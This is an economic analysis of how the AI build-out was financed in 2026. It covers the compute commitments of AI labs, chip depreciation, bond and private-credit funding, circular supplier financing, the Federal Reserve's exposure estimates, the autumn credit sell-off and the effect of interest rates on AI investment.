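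OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, but by July it had raised the figure to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The July presentation also showed a lower total for future cash burn, $278 billion, but this looks doubtful now that OpenAI has overshot its forecast for the first year.

Anthropic's finances are the best evidence that frontier AI can pay for itself. Its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also generated $3.9 billion of cash from operations in the first half of 2026.

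Labs that put off long-term commitments pay more for computing capacity, at least while compute is scarce. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. It named this spending as a main reason for the quarter's loss, along with $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for the donation programme.

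Anthropic has responded by committing to spending much further ahead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), its purchase and lease commitments came to $900.9 billion by 10 November, mostly for computing. About $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue of $68 billion at its third-quarter pace. From then until the end of 2030, payments average about $117 billion a year, so revenue must grow by roughly three-quarters from that pace just to cover these commitments.

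That is modest by the standards of the past year, but the costs are much more certain than the revenue. Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by usage, many of whom can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future sales. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion in computing deals listed in its first prospectus.

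Anthropic could survive a bad year or two. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and that its share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion. Together these would cover about three years of payments at next year's level. OpenAI has less protection. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI has $750 billion of compute commitments through 2030 and has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion. If that report is right, the $20 billion would cover less than half of this year's cash burn.

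### How do tax write-offs change the sums?

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the United States enacted in July 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable profits in the year they start using it. Servers and chips qualify, but companies still deduct the cost of a data centre's shell over 39 years. The act also restored immediate deductions for research carried out in the United States.

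The write-off mainly changes when a company pays tax. At the federal tax rate of 21%, a company that buys $100 of servers in 2026 saves $21 in tax in the first year. Under the old law, it would have saved about $7.60 in the first year and the rest over the next five. At a 10% discount rate, getting the saving earlier is worth about $2.50, so the law works like a 2.5% price cut on the servers.

A hyperscaler that spent $130 billion on American servers in 2026, and had enough taxable profit, would pay about $17 billion less tax that year. That saving is small compared with the uncertainty about demand, but companies get the cash when they need it.

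The law hardly changes the choice between investing now and waiting. In the worked example, a 21% tax with an immediate write-off reduces the cost of failure from 100 to 79, but it reduces the prize by the same proportion. Investing now is then worth 24 and waiting is worth 57, and the threshold for the late entrant's share stays at 64%. A temporary write-off would have given companies a reason to invest sooner, but Congress made this one permanent.

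The write-off also favours established companies with large profits elsewhere, because they can deduct a failed AI investment from those profits. OpenAI has no such profits, so it must carry its losses forward to deduct from any future profits. It benefits sooner only if the companies it rents from pass on some of their tax savings through lower rents.

### How long do chips keep their value?

Companies use a different schedule for the profits they report to shareholders, and that schedule matters more to the argument about overspending. Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over six years. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued that AI chips last only two or three years. He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation, the yearly charge for ageing equipment, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

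Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years because that is how long the chips stay in service. The hyperscalers have disagreed with each other. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

Chips that have a shorter life must earn much more each year. For a 10% return, $100 of servers has to bring in about $23 a year after running costs if it lasts six years, and about $40 if it lasts three.

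Burry and Nvidia could both be partly right, because a chip can keep working long after it has lost most of its value. Suppose the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 40% a year. After three years, new hardware does the same work for 36% of the original price. If the price of renting a chip falls at the same rate, a chip that runs for six years earns 73% of its income in the first three. Under Alphabet's method, its book value would then still be half its original cost, with only 27% of its income to come.

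A shortage of compute can keep rents on old chips high, which has helped the companies so far. That may be changing, as The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in early December. Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, but it now plans to buy some of its own chips and set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It will then bear the loss if the chips age quickly.

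### Are companies spending too much?

Companies keep spending partly because demand for compute is already high. Anthropic paid extra for compute at short notice because it could not otherwise get enough, and it still made an adjusted profit. Microsoft's finance chief has pointed out that a hyperscaler that builds too much can use the spare capacity for its other products and delay its next order of chips. If it builds too little, it may lose customers for good. For a very rich company, an enormous possible return can also justify a large risk of wasting the money.

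Critics can point out that every company is making this calculation about the same prize. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, so an early lead did not secure the market. But Anthropic had been training frontier models throughout, so its success does not show that a company can wait and enter later. Rivals have also been cutting prices. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI won back customers partly by cutting its prices aggressively.

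Buyers of compute also face what auction theorists call the winner's curse. Each company has to estimate what AI will earn, and the most optimistic will buy the most. Even if the estimates are right on average, the biggest buyers will tend to be companies that guessed too high.

The income needed to justify the spending is very large. To earn 10% on the $777 billion forecast for 2026, companies would need about $146 billion a year from it after running costs, if they divide the money between servers and buildings as Alphabet does. If the chips last only three years, companies would need about $233 billion. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $108 billion a year, before their own costs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the hyperscalers have many other customers and not all the investment is for AI. But the companies expect to invest much more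 in 2027, and that money will need to earn a return too.

Spending that is excessive for shareholders may still be worthwhile for society. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013) that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it, mainly because other companies learned from it. A company that considers only its own profit will therefore do too little research. Rivalry encourages it to do more, because it counts customers taken from a competitor as a gain, although society gains nothing when they switch. Spending on duplicate data centres to win the same customers is harder to justify than spending on new methods that everyone eventually learns. The 2013 estimates do not include the possible harms of more powerful AI.

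The spending looks defensible for profitable hyperscalers, and for Anthropic if its growth continues. It looks much riskier for OpenAI, and probably too high for the industry as a whole unless demand keeps growing quickly and chips hold their value for five or six years.

Doubts about returns are therefore unlikely to make one company cut back alone, because it would fear leaving the market to the others. But if one or two leading companies did cut back, a late entrant could expect to keep more of the profits, and the remaining companies would have less reason to hurry. Spending driven by rivalry may therefore hold up longer than ordinary investment when the outlook worsens, and then fall faster.

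## Who finances the build-out, and who is exposed when lenders pull back?

The cost of building AI infrastructure has outgrown the profits of the companies building it. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, projects that AI data centres, their power supply and their chips will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). How much a loss of confidence would slow AI depends partly on who supplied the money, because some sources of funding can disappear within weeks.

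### Where does the money come from?

Lenders cannot withdraw a company's operating cash, the money left from its sales after paying its running costs. Until 2024, this cash covered most of the largest technology companies' capital spending, as Stefan Hepp explains in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. But in the third quarter of 2026, the five hyperscalers together spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026).

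Corporate bonds filled much of the gap. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a hyperscaler repays it out of its whole business, however its data centres perform. The five companies sold about $28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, and $120 billion in 2025. They sold $296 billion between January and early November 2026, more than Goldman had forecast for the entire year.

Equity is money that investors give a company in exchange for a share of it. The company never has to repay it, so equity suits research that may earn nothing for years. But shareholders are the first to lose money if the company fails. Young labs raise equity from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in private companies, and increasingly from their own suppliers. Larger companies can sell shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November.

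Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make directly to borrowers, without a bank or a public bond sale. Morgan Stanley expected it to supply about $800 billion of the build-out's debt between 2025 and 2028, and corporate bonds to supply only about $200 billion, according to figures cited in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The hyperscalers alone sold twice the forecast amount of bonds in less than two years, so the public market has supplied far more debt than Morgan Stanley expected.

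Goldman sees private funds, which have $4.6 trillion still to invest, as the fallback when other lenders hesitate. That figure covers every kind of private investment, so only a fraction could go to data centres. Some private lenders are also under strain. According to the Chinese business news service Yicai, the Federal Reserve found that business development companies, funds that lend to smaller firms, were limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving them than coming in.

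The remaining source is project debt. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, often called a special purpose vehicle, to own a data centre or a batch of chips and to borrow against them. If the project fails, lenders can normally claim only what the entity owns. Hepp estimates how much of each kind of debt is outstanding:

| Type of debt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | $520 billion |
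| Loans to data centres and other projects | $250 billion |
| Private credit (a rough estimate) | $200 billion |
| Securities backed by infrastructure and other assets | $60 billion |
| Specialist compute companies' loans secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion |

### How a data centre borrows against its tenant

Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is the best-documented example of project debt. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion and kept the rest. In October 2025 their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from bond investors. The site will cost about $30 billion, so debt pays for roughly 90% of it.

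Beignet will repay the bonds out of Meta's rent, which starts in 2029. Its lenders wanted twenty years of guaranteed income, but Meta did not want to be tied to one site for that long. They settled on five four-year leases, running to 2049. Meta can leave part or all of the site whenever a lease ends. Beignet then offers the vacated part for sale, and if it sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. If the minimum were $20 billion and the site sold for $12 billion, Meta would pay $8 billion.

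The promise to cover a shortfall, called a residual value guarantee, makes repayment of the bonds depend much more on Meta's finances than on what a used data centre is worth. The rating agency S&P therefore gave the bonds an A+, one notch below Meta.

The arrangement costs Meta over $5 billion in extra interest over the life of the bonds. They yield 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid on its own bonds. In return, Meta's accounts show neither the future rent nor the guarantee as a debt, although Meta is certain to owe one or the other. He argues that this protects Meta's credit rating and, above all, its share price, because investors value Meta like a software company that needs few physical assets.

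That advantage may be shrinking. S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's rating in late October 2026, partly because of Meta's obligations outside its recorded debt. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has called such deals "shadow borrowing" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The BIS also warned that banks often provide funding lines to the vehicles used in these deals, so if a vehicle could not refinance its debt, the problem might spread to its bank.

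### How circular financing links the losses

Hyperion's financing depends on Meta's strong credit. A neocloud or an AI lab has weaker credit, so a supplier with a stronger credit standing sometimes backs the borrowing. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to borrow $35 billion for Anthropic's computing. The vehicle buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips. Broadcom, which supplied them, has promised to cover any shortfall for the senior lenders, but the junior lenders can rely only on the proceeds from the sale.

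This is a form of circular financing, in which a supplier funds or guarantees the customers who buy its products. Nvidia has done it on a larger scale. In September 2025 it agreed to buy, for up to $6.3 billion, any computing capacity that CoreWeave, a neocloud that buys its chips, could not sell to anyone else. The opinion article *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI.

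An example shows who loses when the final customer fails. A neocloud buys $100 of chips with $20 from its shareholders and an $80 loan. The chipmaker guarantees the chips will resell for at least $60 and has invested $10 in the lab that rents them. The lab then collapses, and the chips sell for $30.

| Party | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neocloud's shareholders | $20 |
| Lender | $20 |
| Chipmaker, on its guarantee | $30 |
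| Chipmaker, on its stake in the lab | $10 |

If several labs failed together, many used chips would go on sale at once. If the price dropped to $10, the chipmaker would owe $50 on the guarantee while hardly anyone was buying its new chips. Hepp compares Broadcom to the companies that insured mortgage bonds before 2008, which were least able to pay when lenders needed them to.

These deals can be reasonable, because a chipmaker knows better than a bank what its chips can do and can help a customer with real demand grow sooner. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that the large cloud and chip companies' stakes in labs and cloud start-ups, worth more than $100 billion, are small compared with the investors' resources, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). But he added that the money is essential to the companies receiving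 it, and that they will eventually need to replace it with revenue from paying customers. A supplier that stopped investing could therefore harm its customers more than itself.

Outsiders also struggle to see how far the links extend. In June the BIS warned that companies disclose the terms of such deals poorly and might pledge the same asset to more than one lender, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

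### What did the Federal Reserve count?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, first examined data-centre finance in detail in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) give the report's main figures. The seven companies in the table are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

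| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over $680 billion | New debt for advanced computing, issued in 2026 by October |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding |
| About $800 billion | All recorded debt of the seven companies |
| Over $1 trillion | Leases the seven have signed but not yet begun |
| Over $2 trillion | The seven companies' guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay whether or not they use what they ordered |

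EconoTimes reports that the seven companies' recorded debt had already passed $800 billion by mid-year, while Barr said he expected it to pass that level before the end of December.

These figures overlap, so their sum would be meaningless. Most of the $680 billion is also part of the $1.1 trillion, since bonds sold this year are still outstanding. Leases and project debt overlap too. Beignet will repay its bonds with Meta's rent, so adding the rent to the bonds counts much of the same money twice.

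The $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees is also a maximum. A company pays on a guarantee only if something goes wrong, and then it pays only the shortfall. The total counts later payments in full, although at a 5% discount rate $100 due in fifteen years is worth $48 today. Some of the contracts buy electricity or computing that the companies would need anyway.

Even so, a good part of the money is due soon. Goldman's separate count for the hyperscalers includes $1.9 trillion of unconditional purchase commitments, $685 billion of which is due by the end of 2027. If operating cash falls short, the companies will have to borrow or sell shares to pay.

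### Who would bear the losses?

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, related financing vehicles, private credit funds and utilities. Much of this is lent to healthy companies, so the total is a poor guide to likely losses. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier debt.

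Hepp estimated that if AI-related shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion of their value, lenders would permanently lose only $60 billion to $140 billion, roughly 6% to 13% of the debt he counted. Lenders would lose much less than shareholders because a company can keep paying interest when its share price falls. Private credit funds would lose first, along with the pension schemes, endowments and private-equity-owned insurers that invest in them. Banks would lose less because they usually have the first claim on a project's assets.

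*Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, called the risks to financial stability moderate. In June, the BIS warned that a sudden repricing of risk could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 financial crisis. Hepp's argument about the banks seems stronger, since many of these lenders do not depend on short-term funding that can vanish overnight. But his result depends on assumptions about private loans, which nobody can observe well. Barr also worries that hedge funds have borrowed so heavily that they could be forced to sell quickly in a falling market.

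The pace of AI depends more on whether lenders keep lending than on how much they have already lost. Hepp expects trouble to appear gradually, through failed refinancing and delayed projects. That would strain the financial system less than a crash, but it would hurt companies that need the money this year at least as much.

### How did the 2026 sell-off unfold?

In September, before prices fell, investors were competing for bonds from banks and industrial firms but were cautious about AI-related bonds, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). They had been offered many AI-related bonds, as companies including Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had borrowed about $500 billion since 2024, The Straits Times reported in *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026).

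CoreWeave was hit early. On 14 October its shares fell about 15.5% and the yield on its bonds rose above 15%, up from 10% in July, as Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*. They found no clear trigger, though high inflation figures had pushed up government bond yields that morning. CoreWeave's chief executive told staff that the market had misunderstood the company.

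The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years, according to an *Economist* article quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). That is about 17% a year. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, they would lose about 10% a year on average, close to the gap between the yields on CoreWeave's debt and government bonds. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for bearing the uncertainty.

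Several companies put off selling shares to the public around the same time, including Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator backed by Nvidia. A company that postpones its listing has to find the money elsewhere or build less in the meantime.

The November midterm elections added a second shock. Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships, and many of the winners had promised to limit data-centre construction. On 5 November the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100, which contains more technology companies, fell 6.4%. Goldman's economists did not expect federal rules to change much. They saw state and local governments as a more immediate threat because temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity, but they expected any bans to be short.

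Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned on 12 November after 33 years, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily. Between its record on 6 October and 17 November, the company lost nearly $2 trillion, or over 30%, of its market value. Huang's resignation cannot have started the fall, which began five weeks earlier, but it added uncertainty about a company whose guarantees support other firms' borrowing.

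By early December investors were distinguishing sharply between borrowers. Reuters measured how credit spreads changed on 110 bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033. A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on a safe government bond, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The table combines results from The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) and 中财网's *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026).

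| Borrower | Median rise in spread over three months |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 basis points |
| Hyperscalers including Oracle | 18 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle alone | 178 |
| Neoclouds such as CoreWeave | 557 |

The rise would add about $15 million a year to Alphabet's interest bill on $10 billion of new debt, and $557 million to a neocloud's. Neither pays more on fixed-rate bonds it has already sold, so the rise hurts a company when it has to refinance or borrow to expand. Neocloud bonds now yield about 17.5%. If a company borrowed the full price of its servers at that rate, it would need to earn about $28 a year after running costs on every $100 of equipment to repay the loan in six years, compared with $23 at 10%.

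Oracle is a hyperscaler with large established businesses, yet its spread in the table rose more than the typical data-centre project's, because its debt is far larger than the cash it generates. Investors seem to care less about what a company does than about whether it can pay without borrowing again.

### Why do hot markets fund riskier experiments?

Companies that must repeatedly raise equity face a similar danger. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compared American start-ups that received their first venture funding in busy and quiet years. Those first funded in busy years were less likely to reach the stock market, but the ones that did were worth more when they listed and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Investors in a boom were evidently backing riskier companies, rather than simply worse ones.

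Their later paper, *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017), explains why. Venture investors pay for a risky idea in stages so that they can stop after a bad result. That works only if someone will fund the next stage after a good result.

Take two projects that each cost 10 to test and another 100 to finish. The risky one has a 10% chance of passing the test and would then be worth 300. The safer one has a 90% chance and would be worth about 122. If investors can stop after a failed test, the risky project gains 10 on average:

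*0.1 × (300 − 100) − 10 = 10*

The safer project also gains about 10. Suppose there is an even chance that a cold market will leave either project without money for its second stage. Each then gains nothing on average. The founders could protect themselves by raising all 110 at the start, but if they would spend the money whatever the test shows, investors would lose the chance to stop the project.

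| | Risky project | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain with funding in stages | 10 | 10 |
| Average gain if the second stage may go unfunded | 0 | 0 |
| Average gain with all the money up front | −80 | 0 |

Raising money early therefore costs little for a safer project but is ruinously expensive for a risky one. When investors fear a funding freeze, they move towards safer ideas. Risky projects already under way can then fail even after a successful test, just because investors don't fund the next round.

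New AI labs fit this pattern well. In July 2025 investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, before it had released a product. A lab like that could run out of money when investors pull back, even if its idea was excellent. The loss to AI progress would be hard to measure, because nobody would know which abandoned ideas would have worked.

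Hyperscalers are much closer to the safer project, and they have been raising money early. Goldman thinks companies sold some of the bonds in the autumn rush to secure funding for 2027 while they could. Meta told regulators that it needed to lock in capital before its competitors used up the available financing. Raising money early is sensible for Meta, but it leaves less for later borrowers.

Venture funding was already falling before October. Minevich puts global AI funding at $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. The decline is a warning, but funding has not frozen. The third-quarter total still equals an annual rate of more than $400 billion, and a single round for a frontier lab can distort a quarter's total.

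### What was cut, and what went ahead?

The hyperscalers kept borrowing, selling $67 billion of bonds in about a week around the elections. That included more than $25 billion from Microsoft, in its first dollar bond sale since 2017. But in early November AI-related borrowers paid about 18 basis points above the yield on comparable existing bonds, compared with less than 7 for other companies. Goldman doubts that even several downgrades would shut the AI-related borrowers out of the market, because most start with high credit ratings.

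They also kept their building plans through the first month of the sell-off. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft gave their upbeat guidance for 2027 in late October, two weeks after CoreWeave's bonds plunged. That was before the stock market fell on 5 November, so the guidance does not show how they responded to that fall.

CoreWeave said it would switch from expensive unsecured debt to cheaper loans secured on Nvidia chips, according to 中财网. This lets it keep buying equipment for now, but each chip it pledges leaves less for its other lenders to claim, which will make unsecured borrowing even more expensive.

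Other neoclouds may have had to shelve bond sales. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) describes neoclouds doing so and banks demanding tougher terms even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment. The site produces its articles with AI assistance, so this is weak evidence, though it fits the rise in spreads.

Postponed listings and more expensive loans are much better documented than cancelled data centres. Some cancellations may not have shown up yet, because a developer who failed to raise money in November might not have planned to start building until 2027. Small developers also have little reason to announce that they have given up. So far, tighter financing looks more likely to shift future computing capacity towards the richest companies than to reduce the total by much.

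Frontier labs could still raise money, at least if investors liked their accounts. Anthropic completed its record share sale after the November stock market fall, and its shares rose on their first day of trading. OpenAI is in a weaker position, since it still spends more cash than it brings in and has reportedly cut its fundraising target. Its Ohio campus depends on a guarantee from Nvidia, so a further loss of confidence in either company could make it harder for the other to raise money.

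## Do higher interest rates slow AI investment?

A central bank can raise borrowing costs for nearly everyone at once, whereas a loss of confidence in a neocloud raises them only for that company and others like it. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate in September 2026, for the first time in three years, and traders expect another increase on 9 December. How much higher rates slow AI investment depends largely on how long the assets last and how safe the borrower looks to lenders.

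### What does a higher rate add to the cost of a chip?

An asset costs its owner money in two ways. The owner pays interest on the purchase price, or gives up the interest that the money could have earned elsewhere, and the asset loses value. For a single year:

*yearly cost = price × (interest rate + share of value lost)*

At 5% interest, owning $100 of chips for a year costs $25 if they lose 20% of their value. Owning a $100 stake in a power plant that loses 4% of its value costs $9. Raising the interest rate to 7% adds $2 to each cost, an increase of 8% for the chips and 22% for the power plant.

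These figures cover only the first year, and the interest falls as the owner recovers the money. A better comparison turns the whole cost into equal yearly payments, like those on a fixed-rate mortgage. If *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the asset's life in years:

*yearly payment = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

| Asset costing $100 | Rise in interest rate | Yearly payment before | Yearly payment after | Increase |
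|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip that lasts 5 years | 5% to 7% | $23.10 | $24.39 | 6% |
| Power plant that lasts 25 years | 5% to 7% | $7.10 | $8.58 | 21% |
| Neocloud's chip that lasts 5 years | 10% to 17.5% | $26.38 | $31.62 | 20% |

The power plant is more sensitive to interest rates than the chip because its owner's money is tied up for much longer. At 5%, interest makes up 44% of payments on the plant but only 13% of those on the chip. The neocloud's chip becomes almost as sensitive only because the neocloud's interest rate rises much further.

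A data centre's sensitivity to interest rates is closer to that of a chip than to that of a power plant. If a company puts 65% of its investment into servers and 35% into buildings, as Alphabet does, and the buildings last 25 years, a rise in interest rates from 5% to 7% adds about 8% to the data centre's yearly cost.

These increases are small compared with how fast chips improve. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, a 6% higher yearly cost offsets about two months of improvement. When the calculation includes the fall in rents as newer chips arrive, the two-point rise adds only about 4% to the rent a chip must earn.

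Even the power plant's 21% increase would add little to an AI company's costs. At an assumed price of $60 a megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre running at full power would spend about $530 million a year on electricity. If the site cost $30 billion, its chips and buildings would cost about $5 billion a year. Raising the whole electricity bill by 21% would add only about 2% to the site's total annual cost. The greater risk is that higher rates stop developers from building the power plant at all, although a technology company that badly needs electricity can prevent that by signing a long-term contract to buy its power.

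### How else do higher rates reach AI companies?

Higher rates also reduce share prices, because investors value a share by the profits they expect and discount future profits more heavily when rates rise. At a discount rate of 8%, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $46 today. At 9% it is worth $42, or 9% less. The same profit due in two years loses only 2% of its value. A lab that expects to earn most of its profits in the 2030s is therefore more exposed to higher rates than a company that is already very profitable. If the lab's share price falls by 8%, it has to issue about 9% more shares to raise the same amount.

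Large companies respond more slowly than this arithmetic suggests. They usually approve a project only if they expect its return to exceed a set minimum. In textbooks, this minimum equals the company's cost of capital, the yearly return that its lenders and shareholders require, so the two rise and fall together.

Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, used transcripts of companies' calls with analysts to study how changes in the cost of capital affect the returns companies require on investments. They collected 7,000 statements on these topics from 3,000 companies in 20 countries, going back to 2001. A change in the cost of capital hardly affected required returns within two years, but after more than five years, companies had passed on nearly all of it.

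Fukui, Gormsen and Huber (2025) report in *Sticky Discount Rates* that only 15% of companies changed their required return within a year and a half, and 40% within five years. Most companies revised their estimate of their own cost of capital every year, so ignorance doesn't explain the slow response. They apparently preferred to keep a stable rule for choosing projects.

Companies also required returns that were on average three percentage points above their cost of capital, which leaves a cushion when interest rates rise. Suppose a company's capital costs 8% and it requires a 12% return. If its cost of capital rises to 9%, every project that met the 12% requirement is still expected to earn more than its capital costs. The cushion tends to be larger at companies that face little competition, as several of the hyperscalers' older businesses do.

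The same habit weakened the boost that low interest rates gave to investment. The cost of capital fell a lot between 2002 and 2020, but American companies lowered their required returns by less, and the average gap between the two grew from three percentage points to five. These companies invested less than standard theory predicted.

Higher interest rates still affect companies that respond slowly, because the returns they require on investment eventually rise too. This evidence is much more relevant to Microsoft than to a neocloud, because a company that buys chips out of its own profits can ignore a higher rate for a few years, while one that borrows for every expansion has to pay the rate its lender sets.

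### What have past rate rises done to innovation?

Central banks usually raise rates when the economy is strong, so research spending may rise at the same time even if the higher rates are holding it back. To account for this, Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, studied only the part of each rate change that economic conditions at the time did not explain. They used data on these unexplained changes in the United States from 1969 to 2007, based on a method that Christina Romer and David Romer published in 2004.

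For each quarter *h* after a surprise, they estimated:

*x(t+h) = α + β × surprise(t) + γ × z(t) + error*

Here *x* is the logarithm of a measure such as venture capital investment, and *z* contains recent interest rates, growth, inflation, unemployment and bond market conditions. The coefficient *β* gives the effect of the surprise. The table shows what followed an unexpected rise of one percentage point.

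| Measure | Fall | Time after the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in research, software and other intellectual property | About 1% | 2 years |
| Research spending by listed companies | About 3% | 2 to 3 years |
| Venture capital investment | Up to 25% | 1 to 3 years |
| Patent applications in important technologies | Up to 9% | 2 to 4 years |

Ma and Zimmermann counted technologies as important if companies often mentioned them on earnings calls, such as cloud computing and electric vehicles. Patent applications in other technologies fell only about half as much, so tight monetary policy did more than eliminate worthless projects. Using an earlier estimate of what innovation contributes to the economy, they calculated that output could be about 1% lower after another five years.

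Weaker demand seems to explain part of the fall. Large listed companies, which usually have enough money to continue, also applied for fewer patents, and the fall was bigger in industries whose sales depend more on the business cycle. But venture investors also cut back on young start-ups, many of which had nothing to sell yet, probably because the investors had become less willing to take risks. The Nasdaq share index was about 8% lower for three to four years after the surprise.

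Ma and Zimmermann doubted that the yearly cost of owning assets mattered much. The interest rate surprises they studied kept rates high for only about a year, and research loses value so quickly that interest is a small part of the yearly cost of owning it.

The estimates suggest that higher rates threaten a start-up lab much more than Google DeepMind. If the effects scale in proportion, a surprise rise of a quarter point would reduce venture investment by about 6% and listed companies' research by less than 1%. The 25% figure is rough because the older venture data are noisy. The sample also ends before the hyperscalers took their present form, and the estimates are for surprise rises, whereas investors had largely expected the one in September 2026.

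In *Monetary Policy and Intangible Investment* (2023), Robin Döttling and Lev Ratnovski found that the share prices and investment of companies rich in software, research and brands reacted less to changes in interest rates than those of companies with more physical assets. Such companies borrow less against collateral, so a change in lending conditions affects them less. Their assets also lose value quickly, so interest is a small part of the yearly cost of owning them.

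Only half of this explanation still fits the hyperscalers. Their chips lose value almost as fast as software does, so the yearly cost of owning them still changes little when rates change. But these companies now own or lease very large physical sites and borrow heavily to pay for them, which software companies rarely did. Their weak response to higher rates in the past may therefore be a poor guide to the next few years.

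### What happened to AI when rates rose in 2022 and 2023?

The Fed raised its rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. According to Chicago Booth, venture funding had grown by about 20% a year during the previous decade, when rates were low. It then fell by about 30% a year, and Ma and Zimmermann found the decline in every major sector.

Investment in generative AI, which produces text or images, grew in 2023. Most of the increase came from Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in OpenAI and did not need a venture fund to raise money first. The increase is therefore better evidence about one very rich company than about AI start-ups in general.

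The hyperscalers' capital expenditure fits the same pattern. It fell 3% in 2023, partly because Amazon spent less on warehouses and deliveries, then grew 56% in 2024. The Fed kept its rate above 5% until September 2024, so most of the growth came while interest rates were at their highest in more than two decades. *Sticky Discount Rates* reports that in the early 2020s companies generally told analysts their funding costs had risen, but few changed their required returns.

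This is good evidence that high rates alone do not stop an AI boom. But they could still have slowed investment considerably. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of the rate rises, and the excitement that followed could have hidden the effect. With lower rates, Microsoft might have invested just as much, and dozens of smaller labs might also have found backers.

Computing also advanced quickly during the high inflation and interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s. Ma and Zimmermann suggest that interest rates affect the ordinary pace of innovation but may not stop a technological revolution, in which activity is several times higher than usual. They did not test this idea, and a few historical cases are not enough to establish it.

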